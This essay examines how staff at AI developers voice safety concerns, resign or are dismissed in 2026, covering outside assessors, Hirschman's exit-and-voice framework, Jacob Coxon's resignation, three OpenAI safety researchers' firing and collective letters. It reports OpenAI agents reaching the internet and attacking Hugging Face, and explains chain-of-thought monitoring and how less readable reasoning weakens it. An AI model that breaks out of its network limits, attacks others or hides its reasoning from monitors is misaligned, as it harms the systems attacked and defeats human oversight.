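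Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Critics contrast this with Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

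Staff may hesitate even where the terms allow them to talk. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had accused him of "speaking too much" to outside safety groups. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for this. An employee who has heard the story may want written permission before speaking to an assessor. The companies also choose their own assessors, and Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under voluntary oversight a company shares only what it wants to and hides the rest.

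### What written rules can show

A restrictive contract is much better evidence of what employees risk by speaking up than a protective one. OpenAI's exit agreements show that the company had the power to punish critics, and they told former employees exactly what they stood to lose. A ban on retaliation shows only what the company has promised. Many Amnesty staff would not use its hotline, and some NASA engineers held back concerns despite posters telling them to speak up.

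Even good hotline data can mislead. If a company of 3,000 people receives two safety reports in a year, its staff may be afraid to report concerns, or they may settle nearly all of them in ordinary meetings. A rise to 40 reports could mean the company has become more dangerous or people have begun to trust the system.

It would be more useful to know what happened to those 40 people. Suppose 10 of them left within a year, compared with 4 of 40 colleagues with similar jobs, length of service and earlier performance ratings. Some of the difference could come from people who reported a problem because they were already unhappy, so someone would have to ask those who left why they did. A company could publish the totals without naming anyone, but with only two reports a year, even the totals might identify people.

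Outside assessors could collect some of this evidence by asking staff in private interviews whether they know the reporting policy, whether they would use it, and what they have decided not to report. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would have to confirm the answers before anyone could publish them.

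## Resignations from AI developers as exit and voice

An employee who has objected without success, or who expects to be ignored, can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how the option to leave affects whether people speak up. His framework is still the usual starting point for studying protest resignations.

### Hirschman's framework

Hirschman asked what people do when an organization they depend on gets worse. Customers can buy elsewhere and members can resign, which he called exit. They can also complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Managers who lose customers learn that something is wrong, but not what it is. They learn more from complaints, but complaining takes more effort than leaving.

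Exit and voice can work against each other, because the people who care most about quality are often both the best at complaining and the first to leave. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways performed badly despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and the railways could do without their money because the government covered the losses.

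The same thing could happen at a laboratory. Suppose 20 of its 100 researchers care strongly about safety, and each of them has a 50% chance of objecting to a hasty launch. The other 80 each have a 5% chance. On average, 14 people object. If ten of the 20 resign and the company replaces them with people like the other 80, the average falls to 9.5. Replacing a tenth of the researchers reduces the average number of objections by about a third.

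Loyalty, which for Hirschman meant attachment to the organization, slows this drain. Loyal members put off leaving and try harder to bring about change, and they have more influence if they could leave. A threat to resign is strongest when it comes from someone who would hate to leave but might, because leaders can ignore a threat from someone who will obviously never go and have no time to respond to someone who goes at the first disappointment.

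This changes when an organization is hard to enter or leave. People who went through a severe initiation don't like to admit that joining was a mistake, so Hirschman expected them to notice decline late and then fight harder than others to reverse it. If leaving carries a severe penalty, members can't credibly threaten to leave, and leaders have less reason to tolerate criticism. Jobs at frontier AI developers are hard to get, which could make new recruits slow to see faults. OpenAI's former exit agreements also made it more costly to leave and then criticize the company.

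Hirschman also saw that some people remain affected by an organization after they leave it. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in the public schools. A researcher at an AI developer would likewise remain exposed to whatever it builds if she resigned. She may therefore leave and go on criticizing the company from outside, or she may stay because she thinks it would get worse without her.

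People who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters and could discount their objections as predictable.

### Neglect, and quitting before leaving

In the 1980s, Caryl Rusbult and Dan Farrell added a fourth response, neglect, which means staying but letting things get worse, for example by arriving late, making less effort or ignoring mistakes. They classified the four responses by whether the person acts and whether the response helps preserve the relationship.

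| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Voice | Exit |
| Passive | Loyalty | Neglect |

Loyalty here means waiting patiently for improvement, whereas Hirschman used the word to mean attachment to the organization. An employee who is loyal in this sense stays silent, and a manager could easily mistake her for a neglectful one. The labels also fit protest resignations poorly, since someone who resigns to force a change may be trying to rescue the mission.

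Withey and Cooper (1989), in *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, tested whether people choose among these four responses according to what effort or loss each would involve, whether it would work, and how attractive the organization was. Voice was the hardest to predict, perhaps because its success depends on how someone else reacts. Employees who scored high on loyalty often seemed more trapped than supportive.

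In *Quitting Before Leaving* (2008), Burris, Detert and Chiaburu found that employees who intended to leave offered fewer suggestions for improvement. This detachment helped explain why people with poor relationships with their bosses spoke up less. The study measured intentions rather than departures. If the finding applies to AI developers, a researcher who publishes a fierce criticism on her last day may have said little in meetings for months.

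### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

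He resigned on September 8 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He closed by trying to strengthen the voice of the people who stayed. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his appeal to researchers at AI companies to consider calling "for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down.

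According to the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between US companies but less hopeful about avoiding a global race. He thought avoiding one might require as great a sacrifice as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether.

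He also gave up money. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their equity vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI too.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing ahead. Coxon was describing, as an insider, how people use the race argument, but he did not say that it had stopped anyone from objecting.

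### How colleagues and the company responded

Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him within hours. Hubinger, the alignment lead who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, also wrote that the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem for superintelligence, though he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced models, wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

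Marks's remark doesn't fit the basic model of organizational silence, in which people lower down see a problem and leaders never hear of it. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders already knew about the danger and went ahead because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers were racing too. Coxon describes Anthropic similarly. If these accounts are right, disagreement about what to do, or doubt that objecting would change anything, would explain more of what happens there than fear of speaking up.

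Anthropic's official statement said its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post (paddo, 2026). The blogger points out that although the two agreed about the danger, Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wanted a slower pace without a halt to training.

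Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but the dates alone are not enough to conclude that he changed anyone's mind. Altman and other leaders at OpenAI had voiced similar fears days before the resignation, and the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry. Coxon may have affected the timing or made it easier for executives to agree in public.

*'AI could kill all humans'* (Reuters, 2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new rules after his warning. One House Democrat told Solender (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026) that Congress should "act with urgency".

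On October 5 Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten AI bills. He came voluntarily, at the council speaker's request, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He said that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but that developers of the most advanced models needed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Coxon also told the council that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. An outside assessor could test that claim against company records, so it is more useful as evidence than his estimate that humanity will probably lose control.

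### Other people who left, and one who stayed

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that its leaders would behave responsibly as they approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group, and testified at the same hearing under subpoena. One of his complaints was that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. He had no firsthand knowledge of that incident because he had left more than two years earlier, whereas Coxon had worked at both companies within the past year.

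Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026, when he left to write poetry. He wrote that the world was in danger and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. But he gave no concrete examples, as El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) notes, so readers could not tell whether he meant a skipped test, a commercial deal or something more personal.

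Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind, gave a much more specific account. According to Stan, Turner told the council that he had tried to block a Google contract with the Pentagon. He gave Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and ways to oversee the work, but the company signed before its senior policy staff had finished their review. If this is accurate, Turner followed Hirschman's sequence of voice and then exit. It is less clear whether Coxon took his objections to managers at Anthropic before he left.

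Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities when he resigned, and later that month he joined Anthropic, which he trusted more, to continue similar research. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic and publicly criticizes the state of its preparations. He keeps his access to unreleased models and to the people who decide about them, but executives could come to treat his warnings as routine, as happened with Johnson's officials. Anthropic can also cite him as proof that it allows dissent.

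Two equally worried people may choose differently because they disagree about how much time is left. Suppose a researcher has a 1% chance each month of changing an important decision from inside, while resigning publicly would give them a single 15% chance of having the same effect.

| Time until the decision matters | Chance of success if she stays | If she resigns publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 15% |
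| 3 years | 30% | 15% |

The two options are about equal at 16 months. The numbers are invented, but about 16 months before the end of 2027, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by then. Someone who expects more time has a stronger case for staying. She can also resign later, but would find it hard to return after leaving with a public attack.

### Where the framework fits badly

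Hirschman's customers could switch products easily, but an AI researcher who resigns may lose a fortune in unvested equity. Researchers who leave with vested shares still profit if the company does well, so when they warn about its models, critics can accuse them of protecting their investment or exaggerating what the models can do. VandeHei and Allen report the charge that AI companies use such warnings to hype their products. Coxon's lost equity makes that charge less plausible in his case, though it isn't evidence about the motives of colleagues who stayed.

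Exit is also a weak signal when the alternatives are similar. Hirschman observed that firms with the same fault can exchange dissatisfied customers, leaving none under much pressure to improve. A researcher who dislikes racing at OpenAI can move to Anthropic and find that it is racing too, as Coxon did. Coxon then had to leave the industry to avoid taking part.

Anthropic was founded by employees who left OpenAI. One of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they had felt that safety was not the priority there. Dissatisfied employees who start a rival company give customers a better choice, but when the product poses a danger that everyone shares, they also add another competitor to the race. Whether the founders' exit reduced the risk therefore depends on how well Amodei's "Race to the Top" works.

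How much a resignation affects a company also depends on who leaves. Anthropic could fairly easily replace a pretraining researcher who had worked there for four months. Star researchers are harder to replace, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep them. The unspoken possibility of these researchers leaving may influence a company more than an actual resignation would.

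For most resignations, publicity matters more than the lost labor. Hirschman generally treated exit as quiet and impersonal, but Coxon reached a far larger audience by leaving than he had as an employee. His first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. The difference is hard to attribute to the message, since all three had given similar warnings. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, which suggests careful planning. His colleagues' replies then broadened the story from his own opinion to the whole company.

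Those replies also went against the draining effect, because Anthropic lost one critic but, at least for a while, had more employees criticizing it in public. Mowshowitz, as quoted by paddo, called the replies a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view discover that others share it and begin to say so. The most prominent employees who spoke out led research teams, so their example does not show that junior staff felt equally free to do so.

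### What a resignation can prove

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere about his fears, because he gave up equity and a career in the field. His colleagues' replies are good evidence that other people at Anthropic shared those fears. Neither the resignation nor the replies show that the fears are correct, or that Anthropic broke a rule or punished anyone for objecting. Coxon did not claim that Anthropic had done either.

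His short time there, which some critics put at six weeks rather than four months, also limits his evidence. A newcomer may notice things that others have grown used to, but has seen few launches and may not know how earlier disputes ended. Hubinger and Marks support his statements about what colleagues believed, so those statements depend less on how long he stayed.

Public resignations are also a poor measure of how many people leave over safety. El Observador lists twelve departures with public criticism since 2021, counting the founding of Anthropic as one. Ten were from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. These counts are a weak basis for comparing the two companies, because OpenAI is older and the journalists could only count people who said why they left. Leike's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, did not mention safety when he resigned, and neither did Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer.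 They may have left for other reasons, or may have chosen not to mention safety.

The number of people who leave a company over safety can be much larger than the number who say so publicly. Suppose 40 people leave one company over safety in a year and four of them say so, while eight leave another and four of them say so. Outsiders hear from the same number of people in each case, although the first company has lost five times as many.

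Employees who leave satisfied rarely explain why in public either. A researcher who leaves for a better offer, and who thought her old employer handled risks well, has little reason to post about it, and few people would read the post if she did. The silence of employees who stay is even harder to interpret.

An outside body could get a better answer by interviewing everyone who left a company in a given year, including the satisfied ones, and a random sample of those who stayed. It would ask what concerns they had raised, with whom, and what happened next. If leavers had raised more concerns than similar colleagues who stayed, and lost more of the arguments, that would suggest the company was losing its objectors, as Hirschman feared. If leavers had mostly kept quiet for months, that would look more like quitting before leaving, and managers would have had little chance to respond.

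## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around October 1, 2026, whereas Jacob Coxon chose when to leave Anthropic and how to explain it. The three researchers and OpenAI still disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

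### The dispute over readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues describe their work in their October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak looked for the cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability" in OpenAI's newest models. Balesni worked on the same problem and on tests for misaligned behavior. Wang helped lead the safety cases program. Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

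A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitorability is how well people or other AI systems can detect misbehavior by reading that reasoning. If an agent writes that it will look for a way around a network block, a monitor can flag the plan before the agent succeeds. OpenAI's researchers also used chains of thought to reconstruct what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

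Companies could lose this advantage if they build models that reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Such models might be more capable, but a monitor would have less to read. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

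OpenAI's leaders agreed about the danger. Pachocki had said publicly that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The dispute was over what OpenAI had already done. On September 1, The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Eight days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that Astra was "even less auditable" than earlier models (Blumenthal 2026). The leak therefore involved both a trade secret and a political embarrassment, so it is hard to infer OpenAI's motive from its anger about the leak.

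### Contacts with METR and Redwood

OpenAI had let METR examine the Hugging Face attack and made Korbak the main technical contact. The company told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyze the logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says he removed company secrets from his proposal and got OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt before sending it to him.

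Greenblatt's roles made it hard to tell which conversations with him were official. He had publicly called for an investigation, was working for the assessor that OpenAI had let in, and had written the proposal that inspired Balesni's. A message to him could be part of Korbak's job, an authorized consultation or a leak, depending on its content and on rules that the three say OpenAI was still writing.

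### The leak inquiry

Within weeks of The Information's story, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

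Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

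Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because careful people use them too. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent employees use them, an investigator who thought there was a 10% chance that someone had leaked should raise that estimate to only about 14%. But an innocent employee can't use messages that have disappeared to clear their name, and using an unapproved app may break OpenAI's misconduct policy whatever the messages contain.

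| Point | Status | What each side says |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation | Agreed | |
| Korbak and Balesni used Signal with Greenblatt | Agreed | OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason |
| Wang had access to an executive's e-mail | Agreed | OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself |
| The three shared confidential information outside the company | Disputed | OpenAI suspected a leak; all three deny sharing any |
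| OpenAI's rules were clear | Disputed | OpenAI says they were; the researchers say they followed the norms of the time |
| Their safety concerns contributed to the dismissals | Disputed | Korbak believes so; OpenAI denies it |
| Which information they mishandled | Undisclosed | OpenAI has given only general descriptions |
| Who leaked to The Information | Undisclosed | The three and Greenblatt all deny it |
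| What happens to others who break the same rules | Undisclosed | |

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI has a strong interest in protecting its model designs. A competitor that learns how a new design works could copy it within months, and OpenAI could not make the design secret again. Anthropic also withholds model architecture from METR.

The company also says that the case involves much more than a few messages. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. The company's public statement of October 9 referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Financial Express). If that is true, the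 researchers' explanations may leave out the conduct that mattered most.

In the same statement, OpenAI said it had "championed their voices" and would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. An internal memo strongly endorsed the letter's three recommendations: admit outside assessors, keep models monitorable, and protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, and another with Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. So OpenAI was apparently not trying to end all contact with outside safety groups, although it may still have wanted much more control over it.

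OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This protects former staff as well as the company, and a detailed account might reveal the secrets at issue, but it also means outsiders cannot check the most serious allegation. Wang's case is the least clear because OpenAI says her access to the executive's e-mail was not a problem but has not said what the problem was.

### What would show retaliation

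The best evidence of whether the dismissals were retaliation would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Suppose 30 people had used disappearing messages with outside researchers without approval. If OpenAI dismissed two outspoken critics and only warned the other 28, it would be reasonable to suspect retaliation. If it dismissed everyone it caught, or if the two had also revealed a model design, the suspicion would be much weaker.

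Documents could also help show whether managers discussed removing the three before the leak, or whether investigators found a serious breach without knowing the researchers' views. Managers might also have had both motives, if a real breach gave them a welcome reason to dismiss people they found difficult. Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition for a slower pace of AI development, so her signature alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal.

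California's SB 53 might protect the concerns Korbak raised with senior colleagues, if he reasonably believed that the danger was specific and catastrophic. It would not obviously protect his messages to Greenblatt, because the act does not list nonprofit assessors as recipients. The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of November 13. Democrats gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix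 and Jackson, 2026), so they could then demand documents.

California's lawsuit of November 16 is less likely to settle why the three employees lost their jobs, because its claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition and the court need not decide that question. The state accuses OpenAI of putting growth above safety and breaking its own internal policies when it tested models (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

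### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the line between consulting and leaking

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety. OpenAI accused both of leaking. As in 2026, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and reporters could not at first establish what information was involved (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

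"Leak" can mean either selling a design to a competitor or asking an outside expert to comment on a safety plan. The sale helps only the seller and the buyer, while the expert may find a flaw that insiders have missed. A company can forbid both, but it then loses some of the expertise it needs.

Even a fair rule about secrets will catch safety researchers more often than other staff. Suppose that a safety researcher contacts outside experts 20 times a month, that a product engineer does so once a month, and that one contact in 1,000 accidentally breaks a rule. Over two years, the researcher has a 38% chance of at least one breach, compared with 2% for the engineer. The dismissal of several safety researchers is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI is hostile to safety, but it is a good reason to give people in those jobs especially clear rules and a quick way to ask for permission.

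### Whether colleagues became less willing to speak

A chilling effect depends on what colleagues know about the dismissals, rather than on OpenAI's actual reasons for them. If OpenAI dismissed the three for serious breaches but did not tell their colleagues what the breaches were, careful researchers might become just as cautious about speaking up as if it had dismissed the three for dissent.

Unclear rules make this worse because they deter conduct that the company would allow. Suppose a researcher values the expected benefit of consulting an assessor at 10, and her job and shares at 600. If the rules are clear and she follows them, she might put her chance of dismissal at 0.2%, an expected loss of 1.2. If she is no longer sure what the rules allow, she might put it at 2%. The expected loss is then 12, which is more than the benefit, so she does not consult the assessor.

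Most of the direct evidence comes from the three researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to hear this, but people who stay in touch with him are probably more upset than the average employee. The three also wrote that rumors about them were circulating inside OpenAI, which can discourage employees from speaking up even if the rumors are inaccurate.

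OpenAI says "spirited and highly critical" debates happen there every day. That could be true even if Korbak is right, because researchers might criticize a training plan in a meeting and still stop writing to METR. The dismissals did not silence everybody, since people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic still talked to Axios in November, though anonymously. If talking openly to an approved assessor seems dangerous, some staff may talk secretly to a reporter instead, which would protect OpenAI's secrets less well.

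OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three researchers. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A useful rule would name the approved apps, the subjects that are off limits and a person who can give permission. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo specifies which staff may talk to that assessor, but a researcher who wants advice from someone elsewhere needs a more general rule.

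### How to test for a chilling effect

OpenAI could compare how many safety concerns staff reported before and after the dismissals. A change would be hard to attribute to the dismissals alone, because the same months included the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and a cancelled release. Reports of other misconduct, such as harassment or fraud, would give a baseline, since news about Signal chats should affect them less.

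| Reports per quarter | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety concerns | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| Other misconduct | 50 | 45 | −10% |

If safety reports had fallen only as much as the others, there would have been 36, 12 more than were actually filed. That gap looks like a chilling effect, but with numbers this small, chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in five. Several quarters of data would be more convincing. Formal reports might even rise if people who used to settle worries over Signal now go to Compliance to protect themselves.

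Outside safety groups could count how many OpenAI researchers contacted them each month, and how many asked questions rather than only answering them. This would test Korbak's claim about third parties more directly. It would still miss people who would have made contact for the first time but didn't, and a fall in contacts might reflect a new company rule rather than fear.

An independent anonymous survey could ask staff what they had decided not to raise in the past month, and with whom. After the phone inspections, some might not believe a promise of anonymity. The survey could instead ask whether they had withheld anything, and have each respondent privately flip a coin, answering "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody could then tell whether a particular "yes" was a truthful answer or the result of the coin flip. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come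 from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of all staff have withheld something.

A single survey cannot show a change, and people asked in December how they felt in September may reinterpret the past. The researchers could compare OpenAI staff who work with outside groups to those who don't, and ask the same questions at Anthropic. They should also repeat the survey. If staff became more willing to speak after OpenAI clarified its rules, uncertainty about the rules would be a likely cause of their earlier reluctance. If willingness stayed low, staff might doubt that the company would follow the new rules, or they might have been reluctant to speak before the dismissals.

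## Collective employee letters as voice and as pressure

An employee who signs a letter with 700 colleagues takes much less risk than one who makes the same complaint alone. But once 700 people have signed, employees who doubt or disagree with the letter may feel pressure to sign it too.

### Safety in numbers

Suppose a company would punish five randomly chosen signers of any critical letter. If ten people sign, each has a 50% chance of punishment. If 500 sign, the chance is 1%. An engineer who puts the expected benefit of signing at 6 and the harm of the penalty at 60 will sign once the chance falls below 10%, which happens after 50 colleagues have signed. Each new name also makes the letter more persuasive, so people have less reason to leave it to others to speak up than they do under the voice bystander effect.

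The sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of people who must act before that person joins in. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses riots as its main example but also applies the idea to strikes. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers, because those without tenure have more to lose if few people strike.

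His best-known example also works for a letter. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one name and signs, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 sign.

If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still sign, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two names, so the letter would end with one signature. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would probably describe a united workforce in the first case and a single disgruntled employee in the second, although the two groups are almost identical.

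In general, the number of signers at each step is the number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number who had signed at the step before:

signers at step t + 1 = people with a threshold ≤ signers at step t

The letter stops growing when the two sides are equal, at 100 signatures in the original group and 1 in the changed group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that this fragility decreases if people behave a little randomly. One employee who signs on impulse could fill the gap at threshold 1 and lead everyone else to sign.

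An organizer can also get around the gap by collecting names privately and promising to publish them only if all 100 people sign. Everyone in the changed group would sign, since nobody needs more than 99 others to join them. So how an organizer collects signatures can matter more than a small difference in opinion.

### Signing to fit in

In these examples, people hold back because they fear the company, but the same thresholds can arise when people dislike the letter. Suppose one employee is indifferent to the letter and the other 99 oppose it. Signing would cause the mildest opponent 1 unit of discomfort, the next 2, and so on up to 99 for the strongest. Each signature adds 1 unit of awkwardness for everyone who hasn't signed, and people sign once the awkwardness matches their discomfort. The thresholds again run from 0 to 99, so all 100 employees sign, even though 99 of them oppose the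 letter.

In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economist Timur Kuran defines a private preference as the one a person would express without social pressure. He calls publicly choosing a different one preference falsification. For example, an employee may stay off a letter she supports because her manager dislikes it, or sign one she doubts because her friends have signed.

Rasmusen (1998), in a review of Kuran's book, distinguishes between the benefit people get from a position itself and the reputation they gain by supporting it. Kuran also thought people value being honest about their views. According to the extracts from his paper in *Quick Take*, some people oppose a popular policy even when they know they can't change it and will hurt their reputation. These people are valuable to a company that wants to hear dissent, but a near-unanimous letter will reveal only the few whose desire to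 be honest outweighs the pressure to sign.

### Enforcing a view one doubts

People who give in to pressure may go on to press others. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested this with 52 students who thought they were tasting three different wines in a group. Two of the wines were identical, and the third contained vinegar. Each student first saw ratings from four other tasters, who were simulated by computer. All four praised one of the identical wines and rated the other below the wine with vinegar. Just over half of the students then rated the second identical wine below the first.

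After that, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the group and rated the identical wines equally. Half the students then graded everyone's tasting skill publicly, and the other half did so privately. Students who had gone along with the group rated the dissenter a worse taster than the conformists were when grading publicly, but a better one when grading privately.

An experiment with 76 students and a deliberately meaningless academic text had a similar result. Students who graded it privately gave it 1.56 out of 4 on average, while those who graded it publicly, after four favorable opinions, gave it 2.73. Those who had praised the text then favored its other supporters over a lone critic, and did so more strongly in public.

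Willer and colleagues think people do this to look sincere, and it seems to work. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the same text. The students guessed that this person privately liked the text more if the person had also marked down a critic (7.73 against 6.31 on a 10-point scale). In an earlier computer model by Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), a very small number of true believers could start a cascade in which everyone conforms and pressures everyone else.

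An employee who signs a letter reluctantly might therefore urge colleagues to sign it too, and they would take this as a sign of conviction. But the participants in the experiments were strangers who would probably never meet again, and they risked nothing by criticizing the dissenter. Colleagues depend on one another's approval, which could make the effect stronger, but the risks of criticizing a friend could weaken it. The effect also seems to require that people be somewhat unsure of their own judgment. In a pilot study, students did not go along when the simulated tasters praised the vinegar wine. Employees who are sure a letter is wrong may be similarly hard to sway.

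### Four letters compared

The best-known letters from staff at AI companies differ in almost every respect that affects how to read them.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Altman's return, 2023 | Right to Warn, 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Leave a Pentagon project | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Let staff criticize companies over risks | Help develop tools to slow AI development |
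| Target | Google's chief executive | OpenAI's board | AI companies | US government |
| Signers | More than 3,000, about 4% of staff | 738, about 95% of staff | 13 current and former staff | 1,134 on the first day, share of staff unknown |
| Names | Circulated inside Google | Public | 6 of 13 anonymous | 267 of 1,134 anonymous |
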